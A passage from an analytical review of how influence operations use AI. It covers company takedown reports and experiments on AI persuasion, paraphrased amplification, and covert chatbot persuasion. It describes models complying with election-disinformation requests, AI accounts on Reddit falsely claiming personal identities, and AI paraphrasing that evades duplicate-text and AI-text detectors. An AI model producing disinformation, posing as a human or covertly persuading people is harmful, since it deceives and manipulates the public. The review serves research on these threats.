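The strongest case of AI use for actualization is uncertain. An operator whom Anthropic tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony, with no mention of the UAE, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the UAE case it says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

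Operators have repeatedly used AI for office work, as in Dark Clark. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator at a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, used Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to fire. People working for three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude for campaign plans, manuals and documents for a ministry. RICHDATA has no stage for management, so counting AI use by stage would miss much of what operators ask for.

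### The dispute over reach

OpenAI and Anthropic have rated most of these operations on the Breakout Scale:

| Category | OpenAI's ratings | Anthropic's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two China-linked clusters (June 2026) | Kenyan political tweets |
| Two | Bogus Bylines, comments | LKM Company; Malaysian platform; MEK-aligned network |
| Three | | Iranian state institutions; Bangladeshi fake news; UAE-directed network |
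| Four | Bogus Bylines, articles | Central African radio operation |
| Five | Dark Clark | |

The ratings are hard to compare, even within one company. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. That looks more like Category Two under Nimmo's definition. The MEK-aligned network had satellite television and shortwave radio but stayed in Category Two because it owned those outlets. But the Central African operation was rated Category Four for daily broadcasts on a station that was part of the operation, though local news outlets also carried its material.

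Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made operations faster and larger, but that their quality remains low and they attract limited organic engagement. They call expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations "largely overstated". Anthropic likewise found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement, although it sometimes shut operations down before they could build an audience.

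Two findings in Graphika's own review seem to contradict this. VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, reported that related Russian activity had already achieved very high visibility. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Shadow Play had produced more than 4,500 videos by 2023, and its total views average roughly 27,000 per video. Some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy take this as a failure to engage real people. It is reasonable evidence that few viewers cared enough to respond, but many people watch without commenting, and a view count alone can't separate them from automated traffic. VIGINUM's term, visibility, is broader than engagement,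 because a false story can become visible when journalists debunk it, even if the original posts have hardly any likes.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compared data from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, which the company trained machine learning models to identify. It concluded that operators are becoming more sophisticated, using AI for images and translation so that their posts stand out from low-quality AI material. This may be a real change since Graphika's review. However, better posts do not necessarily reach larger audiences, and the company sells this kind of analysis.

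How operations distributed their material explains their results better than how much AI they used. In a 2024 story carried by LAist, Nimmo said that AI helps operators produce more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. Later cases support this. OpenAI found that operations that place stories in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts, and Anthropic saw the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material. Bogus Bylines used both methods, with similar AI help for each. Its articles appeared in outlets with substantial audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while its social media comments went almost unnoticed. However, even the articles often drew few reactions, and an outlet's follower count does not measure how many people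 read a given article.

### The limits of takedown reports

Takedown reports cover only operations that someone caught. Operators who leave in stray prompts or repeat the same wording are easier to catch, so the low quality that Graphika found could partly result from who gets exposed. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so its report is useful for learning what is possible but not for estimating how common live impersonation is.

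Each AI company also sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operator from OpenAI, which had noticed the same person returning to its platform. The Bangladeshi operator used Claude to write prompts for images that Claude could not make, so another company's product probably made them. Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of Wagner, may be the largest case of this kind. Anthropic linked the Central African operation to it, and OpenAI found possible connections between it and Dark Clark but could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. Lautman reports that researchers at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. An operator who downloads a model and runs it privately would not appear in either company's records.

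Some misuse is hard to recognize even with full records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an operation. Companies may therefore undercount these uses, which are also the ones AI does well for operators.

Engagement is also a flawed measure because it doesn't show what people believe. Some people share stories to mock them, and others change their minds without clicking on anything. A Category Two operation might have persuaded a few hundred people in a group chat, more than a Category Five operation that provoked a minister but persuaded no one.

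Finally, the companies are reporting on themselves. They benefit from showing that they catch misuse and that their products did not make it much worse. Anthropic mentions several requests that Claude refused, including one to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Outsiders have confirmed some of what these reports describe. According to NPR, NBC News found that Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Bogus Bylines. But readers cannot tell from a published article how much of it ChatGPT wrote, and only OpenAI has the operators' prompts.

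## What experiments and measurements show

Takedown reports rarely show how much difference AI made, because nobody knows how the same operation would have gone without it. Researchers can make that comparison by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups, or by following one operation before and after it adopts AI. They have mostly studied AI-generated content and conversations with AI.

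### Content

Researchers were first able to measure a real operation's switch to AI at DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, its operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, they had GPT-3 rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because the operators left a notice in one article saying that GPT-3 had generated it.

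Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This estimate is conservative because it excludes a quiet spell just before the switch, but Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time. Copying and pasting takes little effort, so the main benefit may have been a larger supply of usable stories, because the operators no longer needed sources that already shared their politics. In leaked instructions, the operators asked the model for a cynical tone toward NATO and the US government.

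Wack and colleagues also found a wider range of topics. They used software to estimate how much of each article was about each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, which is zero if it covers one topic and rises as it spreads over more. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix of topics within single articles, so it is weaker evidence about the site's overall range than the change in sources is.

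Researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that DC Weekly published before it began using AI and ten published after. The earlier articles were taken from established partisan outlets. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible with both sets. AI therefore gave DC Weekly more articles of about the same quality. This fits a 2024 experiment in which Josh Goldstein and others found that GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda with little human effort.

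Most of these articles served to make the site look like a newspaper so that its operators could plant invented stories there. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one that claimed Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. AI's contribution at DC Weekly therefore belongs partly to the infrastructure stage. The survey provides little evidence about whether AI would help anyone invent better false stories.

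An operator also needs a model that will produce disinformation on request. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 2,200 requests for material such as false voting dates for parts of London and invented scandals about members of Parliament. Most of the models complied when asked directly. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections. In experiments with 2,340 people, readers failed to recognize text as AI-written more than half the time for almost every model released since 2022. They judged text from two models to be human-written more often than text that people had written.

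Loth and colleagues got a similar result from 504 people who made 2,438 judgments about news fragments. Participants recognized AI-written text 58.4 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and recognized fake news 68.1 percent of the time. People who said they knew more about fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. The newest of the study's seven models was GPT-4o, from 2024, and text from current models is probably harder to spot.

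Loth and colleagues found that accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2 percent in participants' first ten judgments to 60.9 percent in their twenty-first to thirtieth, which might mean that large volumes of material tire readers. This is the weakest of their results, and they call it exploratory because they did not track the same people over time. The average participant made fewer than five judgments, so only a small and probably unusual group can have made more than twenty.

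People can fail to recognize that a text is AI-written and still not believe it. Posts by human trolls show no signs of machine writing, yet readers ignore most of them.

### Amplification

In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI improves the old tactic of posting the same words from many accounts. They took repeated tweets from two American campaigns, one alleging that the 2020 election was stolen and one claiming that an elite had exploited the COVID-19 pandemic, and had ChatGPT reword them. They showed 1,200 Americans sets of posts containing identical copies, AI paraphrases or unrelated messages.

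Neither identical copies nor paraphrases significantly increased belief across the whole sample. An exploratory analysis found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. Compared with the control group, people who saw paraphrases thought more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim. Identical copies had no significant effect on this measure, but the difference between copies and paraphrases was not significant either. Copies made people less willing to share a post, while paraphrases did not. Participants recognized both kinds as attempts to persuade, rating them above 5 on a six-point scale of persuasive intent.

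Paraphrasing had a clearer advantage in avoiding detection. The paraphrases had a 44 percent more varied vocabulary than the copies and kept nearly the same meaning, so a filter that looks for duplicate text could miss them. The best of five AI-text detectors was right only about 64 percent of the time on the election posts. These results support the expectation that AI would help operators hide repetition, but give much less support to the idea that rewording makes repetition persuasive. However, the participants saw the posts in one sitting, while a real campaign can last for months.

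Releasing a thousand coordinated bots on the public would be unethical, so some researchers simulate disinformation campaigns instead. In *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), language models play both the operators and the audience on an imitation social network. The main tests used 13 pairs of runs for each of two campaigns. Both runs in a pair had 10,000 simulated civilians, and one also had 1,000 AI operators. Olejnik and colleagues measured how much further civilians moved in the operators' direction when the operators were present. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by an extra 0.13 in the first campaign, and trust in public institutions fell by an extra 0.34 in the second.

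The results depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the program changes the civilian's opinion by the product of several numbers, including another model's rating of how persuasive the post is, the civilian's trust in the source and a discount for repetition. If the operators post relevant material and civilians see it, opinions are almost certain to move. All three results were statistically significant, but this only means that the simulator would probably produce them again.

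A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and suggest things to look for. For example, trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose equally, yet civilians posted about Russia nearly three times as often, so an investigator who counted posts could misjudge opinion. The simulation cannot show how real people would respond, and Olejnik and colleagues say it does not estimate real-world persuasion. The operators also had unusually wide reach. There was one operator for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's account.

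### Sustained engagement and actualization

The strongest experimental evidence that AI can persuade people comes from conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and others had UK adults either read a 200-word political message written by a model or discuss the issue with it. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

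*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group talked with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

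| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Replies on social media are usually short, so the AI may have less of an advantage in trolling. Even so, an operator could use the limited version to make every account argue about as well as a coached champion debater.

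The number of factual claims a persuader made predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which claims were false. A persuader therefore seems to lose little influence by lying, which helps a disinformation campaign.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested lying more directly. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, and telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which changed a great deal in response to arguments against the conspiracy but little in response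 to arguments for it. A campaign that relies on its audience to spread its message may therefore gain less than the increase in belief suggests.

The best evidence on actualization is the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, because it measured something people did. Participants talked with either Claude or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But giving away part of a small bonus is easier than joining a protest. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that a conversation's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, and that dense information is less effective at producing political action.

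Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. This fading would matter less for a campaign that needs only one action, such as a vote next week, than for one meant to change people's views lastingly.

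All of these participants had agreed to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when the topic came up. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever it came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a two-choice policy question, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

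People who seldom raised the subject would have heard few arguments, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden arguments are weaker than open ones. It is still informative because it includes those missed chances to persuade, which an operator would also have to take into account. But it covers only one policy, and a troll on social media can start the argument instead of waiting for someone else to raise the subject.

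From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment closer to a real operation, using 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post and another model picked the best. Some replies used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their old posts. Posters could award a "delta" to replies that changed their minds.

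According to iAfrica, the team wrote in a draft of its findings that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that users never raised the possibility that AI had written them. The persuasion figure deserves little weight, because the team withdrew the work and never published a full analysis. Jaidka and Ahmed examined the 1,532 released comments and found that the AI claimed a personal or professional identity in 43 percent of them. Some of its success may therefore have come from claiming experience it didn't have. If so, the experiment would not be a fair comparison of AI and human arguments, though it would still resemble an influence operation.

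The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent, and told its moderators about the experiment only after it was over. In one prompt, they falsely told the models that users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. The university issued a formal warning to the project's leader, and Reddit banned the accounts. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. It also said the researchers had decided not to publish.

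### Persuasion without an audience

Most of the exposed operations got little response from real people, which may seem hard to reconcile with these results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay by an economist, concludes that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. According to its subtitle, this is because AI can win a debate but "can't make you listen".

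*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. A person must first do one and then the other. Experiments measure acceptance, because the researchers pay people to read or talk, but an operation must also get people to receive its message.

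Suppose an operation contacts 100,000 people and one in a thousand stays for a full conversation. If each conversation works as well as the open one in the eight-week experiment, 21 of the 100 who stay will change their answer. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise that number to 42. Getting one person in a hundred to stay, without making the AI more persuasive, would raise it to 210. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure varies far more between pieces of content than persuasiveness does. They add that it is hard to hold unpaid people's attention for 14 minutes.

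The largest experimental effects come from long conversations, but most exposed operators used AI for articles, posts and short comments. When researchers tested that kind of material, at DC Weekly and with the paraphrased tweets, the AI versions did about as well as the human ones. Low engagement with such posts is unsurprising and doesn't show how well a campaign of long private conversations would work.

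Tadepalli's "no" goes somewhat further than the evidence, because nobody has surveyed the targets of an exposed operation to find out whether they changed their minds, and private conversations leave few public traces. Simon (2026) is more cautious in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, writing that turning AI's ability to persuade into real influence "may be harder". An operator might get around the problem by using an audience that someone else has built, as the network that impersonated an Iranian activist did.

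### The stages with little testing

Reconnaissance has been tested only indirectly, by measuring whether a model persuades better when it knows something about its target, and the results conflict. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment that found no statistically significant gain in persuasiveness when GPT-4 had data about the reader. Jaidka and Ahmed cite another in which a model with personal information changed more minds than human debaters did, but lost much of that advantage without the information. Neither experiment tested the earlier work of finding an audience and learning where it gathers, which may matter more if getting attention is the main obstacle. The Zurich team had a model profile real users and randomly assigned some posts to receive replies written without that information, but withdrew this comparison along with the rest of the study.

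Infrastructure has had even less testing. Williams and colleagues included fake social media profiles in their requests, but a convincing profile is only a small part of a working persona. No experiment described here compares how long AI-run and human-run accounts last before a platform removes them. Deployment has also had little testing. The leaked text from DC Weekly shows that its operators had AI score news stories for importance, presumably to choose which to publish, but nobody has measured whether the choices were any good.

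Researchers could study some of this with volunteers on a private copy of a social network. But it is hard to learn whether fake accounts escape a platform's defenses or win strangers' trust unless researchers run them among people who have not agreed to take part. The Zurich team's experience will discourage others from trying that.
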